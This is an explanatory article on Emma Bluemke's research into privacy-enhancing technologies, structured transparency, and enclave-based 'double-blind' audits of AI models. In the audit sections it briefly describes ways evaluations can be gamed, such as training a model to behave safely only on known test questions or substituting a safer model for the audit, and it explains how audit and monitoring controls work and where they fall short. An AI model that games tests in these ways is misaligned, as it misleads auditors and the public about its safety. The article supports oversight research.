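# Emma Bluemke on structured access, privacy-enhancing technologies and compute governance

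## From medical imaging to explaining privacy technology, 2019 to 2020

Emma Bluemke has published research on how people can learn something useful from information that its holder cannot safely hand over. Bluemke first worked on this problem as a student of medical imaging, where the information was patients' scans, and later as a policy researcher concerned with outside oversight of AI systems. A hospital has sound reasons not to give away its patients' records, and an AI company has reasons not to give away its models, but outsiders have legitimate questions that only this material can answer. Most of the methods Bluemke has written about are privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which let someone compute on information, or check facts about it, without seeing all of it.

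Bluemke's doctoral thesis at Oxford, *Magnetic resonance imaging of oxygen nano-carriers for the treatment of hypoxic tumours*, examined whether ordinary hospital MRI can detect the extra oxygen that tiny gas-filled bubbles deliver to tissue. While still a doctoral student, Bluemke began writing for OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds open-source privacy software. Bluemke later worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation. The job was probably research manager, since the University of Oxford's *Biomedical Image Analysis* page lists a GovAI research manager among the people connected with the imaging group. The dates of that job are unclear, as is Bluemke's present job. As of late November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page does not list Bluemke as staff or as an affiliate.

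### Too much access and too little

In August 2019, Bluemke described the shortage of usable medical imaging data in OpenMined's *Privacy-Preserving AI in Medical Imaging*. Researchers who train AI to recognise everyday objects can use ImageNet, a public collection of more than 14 million pictures, but medical imaging datasets typically cover only hundreds of people. Health centres produce millions of scans a year, but these are held by separate institutions, and privacy rules restrict access to them even for colleagues in the same building. The datasets researchers do have are often skewed, because a disproportionate number of the volunteers are young university students. Bluemke proposed separating the use of data from control over it, so that a scientist could run a study on a hospital's scans without asking for a copy.

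A year later Bluemke widened the argument beyond medicine. *Companies have too much access to our data*, published by OpenMined in September 2020, argues that companies have too much access to personal data and researchers have too little. Companies collect, keep and sell personal data in exchange for their services, and people often have to reveal far more than a service needs to prove one fact about themselves. Thieves can steal the stored data, and the companies can use it to steer people's behaviour. Meanwhile, researchers in health, science and economics go without data they need, because it is often the most sensitive.

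Bluemke gave two reasons why the usual remedy, removing names from a dataset and publishing it, falls short. First, much important data will never be published this way because it is proprietary or too personal. Second, when data about people is published, others can link it with other public datasets to identify the people in it. Nobody knows in advance what can be inferred from an apparently harmless record, either. AI can, for example, predict a patient's age and sex from some medical images. In May 2026, the computer scientist Li Xiong warned in RSNA's *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora's Box of Privacy-Related Risks* that scans can still carry patient-specific information after the obvious identifiers are removed.

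The case for privacy technology is stronger for researchers than for companies. Better techniques can help a hospital that wants to contribute to a study but is not allowed to release its records. A company that makes money from holding personal data has little reason to adopt tools that would let it hold less. Bluemke's post describes such tools, including digital credentials that would let a person prove a single fact about their health, but it does not explain what would make a reluctant company use them.

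### How the techniques work

In May 2020, OpenMined began *Privacy-Preserving Data Science, Explained*, a series that introduced the main techniques to beginners. Bluemke is one of 18 contributors thanked by name in the series.

When hospitals use federated learning, a central server sends each one a copy of an AI model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans, which changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The hospitals send back the changed weights and keep the scans. The server combines the changes into one improved model and sends it out again. Google used the method early on to improve word suggestions on Android keyboards without uploading what people typed.

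The changes depend on the data, so someone who runs the server honestly but studies what comes in may be able to reconstruct some of the scans. OpenMined's *What is Federated Learning?* therefore warns that the method is not enough to guarantee privacy. It also lists compliance with data protection law among the advantages, which is hard to reconcile with that warning. Federated learning also costs more than central training, especially while researchers are still adjusting their methods, and each data owner needs enough computing capacity to train. The model's owner takes a risk too, because every participating hospital receives a copy that it could steal or sabotage.

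One way to close the leak is to use secure multi-party computation, which can let the server see only the sum of the hospitals' contributions. In *Secure multi-party computation*, the computer scientist Xavier Leroy (2025) defines it as several participants computing a result together, with each learning nothing about the others' inputs beyond what the result and their own input imply.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 12, 30 and 18 patients with some disease and want to learn only the total. They agree to keep just the last two digits of every sum, so 135 becomes 35. Hospital A splits its count into three shares. It picks the first two at random, 47 and 81, and makes the third 84, because 47 + 81 + 84 = 212, which becomes 12. A keeps the first share and sends one each to B and C. The other two hospitals split their counts in the same way, and each hospital adds up the shares it now holds.

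| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count, 12 | 47 | 81 | 84 |
| B's count, 30 | 65 | 9 | 56 |
| C's count, 18 | 23 | 38 | 57 |
| Sum, last two digits | 35 | 28 | 97 |

The hospitals announce only the bottom row, which adds up to 35 + 28 + 97 = 160. Subtracting 100 leaves 60, the right total. Hospital B has received 81 from A, but that number is random and compatible with any count. A real system works the same way with a limit much larger than 100. The sample code in OpenMined's *What is Secure Multi-Party Computation?* uses a 24-digit prime.

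Addition is easy because each hospital can do it alone on the shares it holds. To multiply two secret numbers x and y, the participants need an outside party to deal them shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of the product ab. The participants reveal x − a and y − b, which disclose nothing about x and y because a and b are random. They then compute shares of xy from these differences and the shares they hold. Every such multiplication requires another exchange of messages, and an AI model involves enormous numbers of multiplications, so OpenMined gives heavy communication as the main drawback. The method also fails to keep the numbers secret if too many participants collude.

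Homomorphic encryption avoids the back-and-forth. The data owner encrypts the data, someone else computes on the encrypted data, and the owner decrypts the answer. OpenMined's *What is Homomorphic Encryption?* includes a toy version that shows how this can work and why it is slow. The secret key is 29 and the message is a single bit, 0 or 1. The owner encrypts the message by adding an even number as noise and then a multiple of 29. With noise of 10 and a multiple of 68 × 29, 0 becomes 1982. The owner decrypts it by dividing by 29 and checking whether the remainder is even or odd. Here the remainder is 10, which is even, so the message was 0.

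Adding 1982 to itself without decrypting it gives 3964, which leaves a remainder of 20. That is even, as it should be. Adding 1982 again gives 5946, which leaves a remainder of 1. That is odd, so the sum decrypts to 1, which is wrong. The error occurs because the noise has grown from 10 to 30 and now exceeds the key. Multiplication makes the noise grow much faster. The noise can't be left out, because an attacker could then find the key from two encrypted messages using the method taught in schools for finding common divisors. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry found a way to reduce the noise by running the decryption step itself in encrypted form. In principle this allows any calculation, but in practice it adds a great deal of computation. OpenMined's explainer lists heavy computation and a restricted range of calculations as the drawbacks, and OpenMined's tools offered a faster scheme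 for people who needed only addition.

Both methods hide the inputs to a calculation, but the result can still reveal private information. In the example above, hospitals A and B could subtract their combined count from 60 and learn that C has 18 patients, however good the cryptography is. Similarly, if the hospitals publish a total of 60 on Monday and 61 on Tuesday, a neighbour who knows that exactly one new patient arrived in between can work out that patient's diagnosis.

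Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to the answer. The formal requirement concerns two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. For every set O of possible outputs, a method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

The number ε (epsilon) measures privacy loss. The smaller it is, the less any one person's record can change the result. For a count, a common choice is noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. GovTech Singapore's *Applying Differential Privacy* gives the noise scale as the most that one person can change the answer, divided by ε. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the scale is 1/ε.

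With ε at 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2, so the hospitals would publish 60 plus or minus a random amount that averages 2. About 95% of the time, the published figure would be within 6 of the true one. Including a given patient in the data makes any published figure at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely, so the neighbour who sees 61.3 on Monday and 58.9 on Tuesday can conclude very little.

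The noise makes answers less accurate, especially for small groups. An error of 2 hardly matters in a count of 60,000 but ruins a count of 3. Repeated questions also weaken the protection, because someone who asks for the same count many times can average out the noise. Data owners therefore set a total privacy "budget" for all the answers they give. The size of this budget, ε, is a matter of judgement, and GovTech Singapore's *Introduction & Core Concepts* notes that there is no consensus on how to choose it.

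Differential privacy limits the additional harm a person faces from having their data included in a study. OpenMined's series describes it more broadly, as a promise that a person "will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by a study. But if a study shows that smokers get a certain cancer, an insurer can still raise prices for every smoker, including those who took part.

### Tools and courses

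OpenMined's *Emma Bluemke* page lists five posts from August 2019 to November 2020: the two arguments about access to data, the introduction to the explainer series, and two pieces on OpenMined's software. PySyft is a Python library that lets a data scientist query a dataset, within limits the owner sets, without obtaining a copy. PyGrid was the network on which owners could offer their data for such queries.

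The April 2020 post, OpenMined's *PyGrid*, summarises a talk by Ionésio Lima Da Costa Junior, who led the PyGrid team. In its main example, a hospital publishes its February birth records to its own node on the network, adds searchable tags, and names the users who may see the real values. A data scientist searches for the tags and receives a pointer, a reference that stands in for the data. The scientist gets an error when trying to copy the records, but can obtain the sum of the babies' weights and divide it by the number of babies to get the average.

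The example gives the exact sum of five babies' weights, so anyone who knew four of them could calculate the fifth, although the post presents the exercise as revealing nothing sensitive. The obvious remedy, automatic tracking of differential privacy, was still on the team's list of goals for 2020. OpenMined warned users in an early PyGrid readme not to protect data with the code because "at present it is very insecure". The software was not yet ready for the use promised in the 2019 medical imaging post, which told readers they could now apply reliable, secure methods without being privacy experts.

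By November 2020 the plan had become more modest. OpenMined's *Duet & OpenGrid* describes a tool for two people, one with data and one with data science skills. The scientist still works through pointers, but to see any result must send a request with a reason, which the owner accepts or refuses. This gives the owner control, but it depends on the owner noticing when a seemingly harmless result reveals private information. OpenGrid was to be a public register where owners could describe their datasets without uploading them. The post also mentions plans for revenue sharing and reputation scores, which partly address the question of incentives that the September post had left open.

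OpenMined then turned to teaching. Its *Announcing the Private AI Series* describes four free courses: one on privacy and society for a general audience, one on the mathematics and programming of the techniques, and two on federated learning, across institutions and on mobile phones. The partners included the United Nations, GovAI (then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute) and Facebook AI. Facebook AI (2020) gave January 2021 as the start of the first course. OpenMined's *Releasing the Second Course in The Private AI Series* mentions several teachers, including Pascal Paillier, who invented a well-known homomorphic encryption scheme. None of the three announcements names Bluemke, so there is no basis for crediting Bluemke with a part in the courses. The ideas in the courses overlapped with a framework for governing information flows that Bluemke, OpenMined's founder Andrew Trask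 and others published in the same period.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Of the four techniques, differential privacy has the clearest record of use. PyCon DE's *Your Data Is Leaking* (2026) lists deployments at the US Census, Wikimedia, Israel's birth registry, Google and Apple. The US standards agency NIST called it relatively mature when it published guidelines in 2025, but said that a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to judge. Protecting privacy in medical AI remains difficult. Research from Imperial College London, published in *Nature* in 2026, found that standard privacy tests of imaging models can miss serious risks to individual patients, particularly those from underrepresented groups. PyGrid no longer exists as a separate project, while PySyft continues and is now also used to audit AI systems.

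A British and American pilot comes closest to what Bluemke hoped for in 2019. According to the Government Digital Service's *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025), cancer registries in the two countries wanted to study childhood tumours so rare that some affect fewer than two children per million each year. Approved queries run inside each registry, and only totals leave. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it is running, adds the totals so neither side sees the other's figures. The system then adds Laplace noise with ε set to 1 and hides any result below 5.

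The registries' approval process took about two months, whereas international collaborations typically need more than a year. Researchers in the pilot could request statistics such as counts, averages and survival tables, but could not train AI models. The pilot had not yet produced real statistics when the account was published in October 2025. The designers used an enclave to add the totals, rather than random shares or homomorphic encryption.

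## The structured transparency framework, 2020 and 2024

By late 2020, Bluemke and OpenMined had explained the main privacy techniques one at a time, but a hospital or regulator still had to work out which ones it needed. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020), published that December, offered a common vocabulary for that decision. Andrew Trask and Bluemke were equal first authors, and their three co-authors came from GovAI and OpenMined. The paper starts from what people want to happen to a piece of information and identifies the guarantees that would bring that about, without introducing a new technique.

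The authors call this aim structured transparency. It means arranging who can learn what, when, and for what use, so that information can be put to wanted uses but not unwanted ones. The name came from Eric Drexler, a writer on emerging technologies, but the aim is much older than computers. A secret ballot lets officials count votes without learning who voted for whom. A sniffer dog can show that a bag contains no bomb without revealing what else is in it.

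### Appropriate flows

The framework builds on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. According to Nissenbaum, people care that information flows appropriately, not only that access to it is restricted. Each area of social life has its own norms about who may share what with whom. OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* gives the example of patients who share medical details with a doctor to get a diagnosis, but object if the same details reach an insurer or employer. People may object even when the information isn't secret. OpenMined's *Yes, privacy is worth the effort. Here's why* points out that any passer-by can see a person sunbathing in their yard, yet most people would object to a picture of it on Google Street View.

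Contextual integrity raises the question of which information flows are appropriate. Communities disagree about the answer, so Trask and colleagues mostly leave it to others. They assume that someone has already settled the goal and ask only how to enforce it. For instance, the designers of an election might decide that everyone should know the totals and nobody should know how anyone else voted. The framework helps them choose a system that meets both requirements.

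### Four problems

Trask and colleagues trace most difficulties with sharing information to the copy problem: once a sender shares information, they can no longer technically control what the recipient does with it, though the law may punish misuse afterwards.

The bundling problem is that people often can't share one fact without revealing others. Someone entering a bar needs to prove only that they are old enough, but a driver's licence also shows their name, address and exact date of birth. They could cut out the date and show only that, but the doorman would have no reason to believe it without the rest of the card, including the photo.

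People often deal with both problems by appointing an auditor or regulator who inspects everything and reports only what others need to know. But this overseer can misuse the information and so needs oversight too, which is called the recursive oversight problem.

In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) added the edit problem to the 2020 paper's list, in which whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient can't tell. The addition was useful because the original list dealt mainly with risks to people who share information rather than to those who rely on it.

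### Five components

The paper divides structured transparency into five guarantees. A given use may need only some of them.

| Component | What it guarantees | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Someone can process information without seeing it | Secure multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption, federated learning, secure enclaves |
| Output privacy | The recipient of a result cannot work back to the inputs | Differential privacy |
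| Input verification | The recipient can check where information came from, or that it has some stated property | Digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a claim is true and reveal nothing more) |
| Output verification | The recipient can check that the agreed calculation took place | Proofs or tests run together with input privacy techniques |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has assurance over who may change the rules | Secure multi-party computation, which can divide control among several parties |

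The paper lists ten techniques for input privacy but none specifically for output verification. The Open University's *Structured Transparency*, a course page on the framework, describes output verification as harder than input verification and still under development.

Trask and colleagues compare the components to sending a letter. The envelope provides input privacy, leaving out sensitive details provides output privacy, the signature provides input verification, and a wax seal provides output verification. For flow governance, they imagine shipping the letter in a safe whose combination only the recipient knows. That comparison is poor because it gives one party all the control. The Open University's version is better because the safe has a separate lock for each person with a stake, so nobody can change anything alone.

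Input privacy protects the people whose data is used from whoever does the computing, and output privacy protects them from whoever receives the answer. The three hospitals that added up their patient counts using random shares had input privacy but not output privacy. A census office that collects everyone's forms and publishes tables with noise added has the opposite. Readers of the tables can't identify anyone, but the office's staff can read every form.

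Privacy also conflicts with verification, because a recipient who sees less has less to check. A tax auditor, for example, ordinarily has to examine a company's payments in detail to detect fraud. Cryptography can ease this conflict. The licensing authority could sign a digital credential, and the customer's phone could then prove that the signed date of birth is early enough without revealing the date. Trask and colleagues believe that such tools largely remove the trade-off, but some of it remains in the case of the licence. The proof shows that the person named in the credential is old enough, but the doorman still needs a photo or some other check that this is the person at the door.

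### Newborns and smart meters

In the paper's open-research example, a researcher wants to know the mean weight of newborns in a city. The hospital holds the records but does not want to hand them over.

For input privacy, the hospital lets the researcher run only that calculation on its records. The researcher receives a number, and the hospital keeps the only copy of the data. The copy problem still applies to the number, which the researcher can pass to anyone.

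The number therefore needs output privacy. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 births on record and counts any weight above 6 kg as 6 kg. Changing one baby's record can move the mean by at most 6 g. If the hospital uses differential privacy with ε at 0.5, it adds noise with a scale of 12 g, which is small compared with a typical newborn's weight of more than 3 kg. With only five births on record, one baby can move the mean by up to 1.2 kg and the noise has a scale of 2.4 kg, which makes the answer useless.

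Input verification would let the hospital prove facts about the dataset, such as whether another experiment has already used it. This helps a researcher who wants to confirm an earlier finding on fresh data. However, a signature can show that the records came from the hospital but not that the staff weighed the babies correctly.

Output verification matters most when the two institutions compete. The researcher can't repeat the calculation without the records, so a careless or dishonest hospital could return a wrong answer undetected. A proof that the requested program ran on the agreed records would prevent this. The proof would also have to show that the hospital added the noise correctly, or the hospital could shift the answer and blame the noise.

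Finally, flow governance could give a funding body or a patients' group a say over access, so that the hospital could not approve a more intrusive query on its own.

The paper's smart-meter example needs fewer of the framework's components. Detailed readings of electricity use can help households save money and cut emissions, but can also reveal when people are at home and which television channel they are watching. Trask and colleagues propose input privacy, output privacy and flow governance, with consumer groups sharing control. They think verification is probably unnecessary because nobody has an incentive to falsify the data.

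This is plausible if the readings are used only to study consumption. If they also determine a household's bill, or a reward for using less power, customers have a reason to tamper with them. The choice of components depends on what each party stands to gain, which can change after the system is built.

### The 2024 revision

Trask and colleagues revised the paper in March 2024 and added four authors to the original five. The new authors were Teddy Collins, Drexler, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac, who had all been thanked in the 2020 version for their help.

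The 2020 abstract begins with privacy and argues that the barriers to sharing are "less fundamental than they often appear". The abstract of the revision, *Structured transparency*, begins with collaboration and sounds less optimistic. It attributes many disagreements over sharing to the copy problem and says this problem can't be solved. Bundling, editing and "recursive enforcement" (formerly recursive oversight) make the copy problem worse, but researchers in various fields have solved parts of these problems. The hope is that combining their work will make sharing less risky.

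This is mainly a change of emphasis. The 2020 version already stated, well into the text, that the copy problem "can never truly be solved". The revision puts that limit at the start, so readers are less likely to think the framework offers complete control.

The revision's introduction also explains that the copy problem can stop a project, because a collaboration goes ahead only if every participant expects the benefit of taking part to outweigh the harm from others' misuse. If n participants all share data with one another, there are n(n − 1) transfers to worry about, which is 6 for three hospitals, 90 for ten and 2,450 for fifty.

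The formula assumes that everyone sends data to everyone else. Fifty hospitals could instead send their data to one trusted centre in only 50 transfers, but the centre would see all of it and need an overseer. Input privacy techniques can provide the benefits of a centre without letting anyone there read the data.

The harms in this calculation include legal trouble, lost trade secrets and bad publicity as well as breaches of privacy. The revision therefore applies equally to a company protecting its products and a hospital protecting its patients' records.

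### Ends and power

Trask and colleagues concede that a precisely enforced flow of information is not necessarily a good one. A company could train an algorithm on fully encrypted data about people's online activity, add differential privacy, and still use what it learns to manipulate them. They call the tools "morally agnostic" and say that one must always ask "ideal for whom?", since the people who design a system may want something different from the people who use it.

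Contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic shows that a harmless purpose does not settle the matter either. In April 2020, Apple and Google announced software that let phones exchange random identifiers over Bluetooth. The identifiers changed every 10 to 20 minutes. Phones stored them and checked for matches themselves, so no central database was needed. The system drew on DP-3T, a protocol by European academics. Lynskey and the legal scholar Michael Veale told a committee of the UK Parliament in *Supplementary Written Evidence* that Veale was one of them. Many privacy experts praised the design.

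The philosopher Tamar Sharon objected on other grounds in *Blind-sided by privacy?* (2020). She drew on Michael Walzer's theory that an advantage fairly won in one area of life should not bring power in others. Apple and Google had earned their position by making digital products, but it now gave them influence over public health, where they had no special expertise, and over government policy, though nobody had elected them. Sharon warned that states could come to depend on such companies for essential services. Better privacy would not prevent this, because the harm does not come from leaked data.

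Britain's experience supports part of this argument. The government had planned an app with a central database. In the essay collection *Data Justice and COVID 19*, the law professor Lilian Edwards notes that the app would have detected contacts with only 4% of Apple phones, which seems to have been the main reason the government dropped it. The companies' design may well have been better for privacy than the government's, but a decision about public health depended heavily on how two companies had designed their phones.

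The paper's concession answers only some of Sharon's criticism. It covers systems with bad purposes, but Sharon's argument applies even if everyone agrees that warning people about infections is good. Flow governance provides a better reply because it can identify one thing that was wrong with the arrangement. By the paper's definition, health authorities and phone users should have had assurance over who could change the system, and they had little. Sharon cites a warning from the privacy researcher Jaap-Henk Hoepman that the platform could easily become a centralised form of tracking.

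The framework doesn't determine who deserves a stake in the first place, or how to win one from a company that controls the infrastructure. Trask and colleagues suggest that legislators could require personal data to stay on people's devices. But in 2020 the companies promoted this design to governments, and a consultant quoted by Sharon called them "the most efficient privacy regulators in the world".

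### Later uses

The simplest use of the framework has been as a checklist. The Open University advises students to decide which guarantee they need, such as input privacy, before considering whether a particular technique, such as a secure enclave, is the best way to get it. It also tells them to ask whether the information flow itself is ethical.

*AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, published by OpenMined in 2025, applies the framework to the supply of training data. Someone who gives data to an AI developer ends up supporting every prediction the model later makes, including ones they would object to. OpenMined calls this "use bundling", and it leads most data owners to refuse. OpenMined proposes keeping general skills such as grammar in the shared model and specific knowledge in separate stores, which the owners could open or close for each prediction.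 The paper's title is too confident, because the proposal rests on three hypotheses that OpenMined says still need testing, including that neural networks can separate general from specific knowledge.

Drexler applied the framework to security monitoring in *Security without Dystopia*, published in July 2024. In Drexler's sketch, AI systems inside a secure boundary search rich sources of information for signs of a planned bombing or biological attack, and report only specific threats. Human investigators can make a limited number of queries about particular cases. Strong evidence of a serious threat allows access to more information, much as a subpoena does, and sensitive steps can require approval from several parties. Drexler compares this to Cold War arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of missile sites but limited how often inspectors came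 and what they could see.

The comparison has a weakness, because the two superpowers negotiated as rivals and each could withdraw if the other cheated, while citizens have no such leverage over a security agency. Drexler says the design would reliably rule out mass surveillance, but this applies only to surveillance by human investigators, since the AI systems would still search everyone's data. The proposal also gathers that data in one place, which the smart-meter example was meant to avoid, so its safety depends almost entirely on who can change the rules. Drexler acknowledges that large systems of this kind would be complex, open to attack and hard to trust.

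## Privacy technology for outside scrutiny of AI, 2023 onward

In the framework's hospital examples, one party held private data and a researcher wanted to use it to answer a question. In March 2023, Bluemke and colleagues applied the same arrangement to AI models. A company holds the model and an outsider wants to test it. The aim is to run the test without giving the outsider a copy of the model or unrestricted use of it.

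### Access without a copy

A company could let everyone examine its model by publishing the weights, but because of the copy problem, it would lose control over how people use them.

Toby Shevlane named the main alternative in *Structured Access* (2022). Structured access means letting people use or study an AI model through a controlled interface instead of giving them a copy. Typically the model stays on the developer's computers and people reach it over the internet. Shevlane, who was thinking mainly of ordinary users, argued that the developer should keep a system's safe abilities available and its dangerous ones out of reach, and must stop users from getting round the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the system.

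Bluemke and colleagues applied the idea to auditors, but wrote only that this kind of access may meet the needs of some types of outside scrutiny. Their claim that it "solves" the copy and bundling problems is too strong. The company keeps its weights and can withdraw access, but anyone can copy the model's answers, and Bluemke and colleagues suggested extra protection against people who try to reconstruct a model from its outputs.

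### One audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 secret questions that test whether a model will help someone build a weapon. The company wants to hide its weights. The auditor wants to hide the questions, because a developer who had seen them could train the model to behave safely on those questions and nowhere else, a risk that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also raises. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that uses a secure enclave to keep both secrets:

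1. The company supplies a dummy model that accepts the same inputs as the real one, and the auditor uses it to write the test.
2. One side rents an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. The enclave's chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the fingerprint of the program it expects, which it can work out from public source code. Each side also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
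4. The auditor uploads the questions and the test code over an encrypted connection. The company uploads the weights and the code that runs the model.
5. Each side reads the other's code. Either can black out trade secrets, and a program then checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
6. When both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipient and shuts down.

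The model's 1,000 answers should go only to the auditor, because the company could guess most of the questions if it could read the answers.

The signed fingerprint shows both sides that the enclave is running the agreed software, but a dishonest company could still upload a safer version of the model than the one it sells. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that a company could use input verification to prove which version the auditor tested. For example, the company could publish a fingerprint of the weights of the model it sells, and the enclave could calculate the fingerprint of the weights it received. Changing a single number in the weights would produce a mismatch.

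### Four other uses

That check covers only the day of the audit, but customers also need to know that the model they use later is the audited one. For this second use, Bluemke and colleagues propose a trusted register of models, audits and findings, with cryptographic evidence that a given prediction came from a registered model. This is more demanding than the audit itself because the evidence has to accompany everyday use.

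The third use is monitoring sensitive conversations, such as those in a therapy app. The company needs to know whether its model breaks the company's rules, but should not read what patients type. A checking program could read the conversations inside an enclave and report only the number of bad replies. From a report of 40 bad replies, the company would learn that something is wrong but not how to fix it, because the examples it would need are in the conversations it has promised not to read.

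Fourth, several parties could share control of a model. Organisations that pool their data, computing power or staff to build one may want a share of the profits and a say in its use. A company could also share control with an outside body to prove that it is complying with a law. Groups of data owners could also bargain by offering access to their data only if the developer shares information about accidents. This works only if the owners keep the data to themselves, since a developer with its own copy has no reason to keep bargaining.

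Bluemke and colleagues add that people could report accidents anonymously while proving, for instance, that they work for a particular company. Microsoft's Bing Chat was then a recent example of why this would help. When it began behaving oddly, people posted screenshots on Twitter, some of them doctored, and readers couldn't tell which were real.

The fifth use builds on a 2019 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. Different groups would submit tests to a digital network. The tests would run on the developer's own cloud, and the groups would receive the results. Someone building an education app could then check that a particular version of a model had approval for use with children. Quick retesting would suit models that change often. But someone has to decide whose tests count, because developers would otherwise favour the easy ones.

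These uses need much of the same software, so Bluemke and colleagues argue that the tools should work together. A researcher's test should be able to feed into an official audit, and the audit should leave a record that customers can check. They compare this to the internet, which depends on open standards that no company owns. Start-ups were already building auditing software in 2023, and Bluemke and her colleagues worried that one firm might come to own the system society uses to check AI.

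The main trials since then have all used OpenMined's PySyft. The library is open source, but its widespread use does not make it an open standard. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave technology, describes a similar "verifiable clean room" for auditors. A common standard would let an auditor write a test once and run it in either system.

### What good scrutiny requires

Later in 2023, Bluemke and nine co-authors, led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, gave a broader account of outside scrutiny in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023). They argued that developers' own assessments are not enough because developers may hide what they know, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years, and even honest developers will miss things. They summarised what outsiders need in the acronym ASPIRE.

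| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Access | Outsiders can query the model, train it further, study versions without safeguards and learn how the developer built it |
| Searching attitude | They look for unknown problems and do not just work through a checklist |
| Proportionality | Riskier models get more scrutiny, as new aircraft designs do compared with altered ones |
| Independence | The developer gives up some control over who the scrutineers are, what they ask, what they can see and what happens to their findings |
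| Resources | Scrutineers have enough time, money and computing power |
| Expertise | They include specialists, for example in biological weapons, and people from varied backgrounds |

The authors support several of these with examples of failures in other industries. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only during tests, which shows the danger of predictable checks. Enron's auditors depended too heavily on the company's management, and a rushed certification contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The authors' recommendations include legal protection for people who test models in good faith, competing teams rewarded for finding flaws, and at least six months of outside testing before the most capable models are released.

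Privacy technology helps mainly with access. It also helps a little with independence, because a company can't object to awkward questions it can't see. But Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever grants access can in effect veto the whole exercise, and encryption doesn't remove that power.

### From Christchurch to Dailymotion

In March 2023, the main practical example Bluemke and colleagues gave was a planned audit of the systems that recommend content at Twitter and Microsoft. Outside researchers would use PySyft to conduct it. The Christchurch Call had launched the project in 2022 with the two companies and the governments of New Zealand, France and the United States. Governments, technology companies and civil society groups formed the Call to combat extremist content online after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019.

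Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe the first phase, which ran in 2023. It included work with Twitter and Microsoft's LinkedIn, but the finding they report comes from Dailymotion, a French video platform. Dailymotion put data about its videos and how strongly its algorithm recommended them on a secure server, and gave the researchers made-up data to practise on. After Dailymotion reviewed and approved their proposed question and code, the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

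This was narrower than an audit of a recommender system. The researchers analysed records of what the algorithm had recommended and could not test it on new cases. They studied suggestive videos rather than extremism, the problem that led to the Christchurch Call. They also had to trust that the records were complete. Beers and Toner say future versions could add protection against companies that delete records or swap one model for another.

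### Testing models in enclaves

The second project was closer to the audit described above. In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic tested an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The institute supplied biology questions and Anthropic supplied the model. Both sides had to approve the code, and only the researcher who started the test received the results. The report's acknowledgements list Bluemke as affiliated with Anthropic, which suggests that Bluemke had moved there from GovAI by late 2024.

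Neither side risked a real secret in the trial, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the test used five rows of a public dataset. Anthropic could read the institute's test code, and the institute could see the model's design. The trial mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a calculation. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds.

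On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, with confidential questions. One set came from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions. AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI auditing, ran that test, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

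The published report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety. The pilot also fell short of the full procedure. Google's engineers could not rebuild the model's software from open-source parts within the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could neither inspect some of the code that handled the secret questions nor check that code against an approved list. Outsiders also could not reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

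Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to vouch for the enclave. The nonprofit OpenMined states in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the questions or answers. That is probably true, but the auditors still had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests.

The computing overhead appears to be small. Trask and colleagues put it below 5% in their 2026 report, although this figure comes from the chip maker Nvidia, not from measurements of the pilot. People's time is now the larger burden. Beers and Toner had praised the Dailymotion project for avoiding extensive legal review, but legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck in the 2026 pilot, where both sides had valuable secrets.

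The method has also spread to medical AI, the field where Bluemke started. IT Brief New Zealand reports that MLCommons and Google Cloud now offer enclaves where developers can test medical AI on patients' data while both the data and the model's code stay hidden.

### Are questions and answers enough?

All of these tests queried or observed the model from outside. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this "black-box" access is too shallow. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor's queries can reveal failures but cannot show that there are none without further assumptions.

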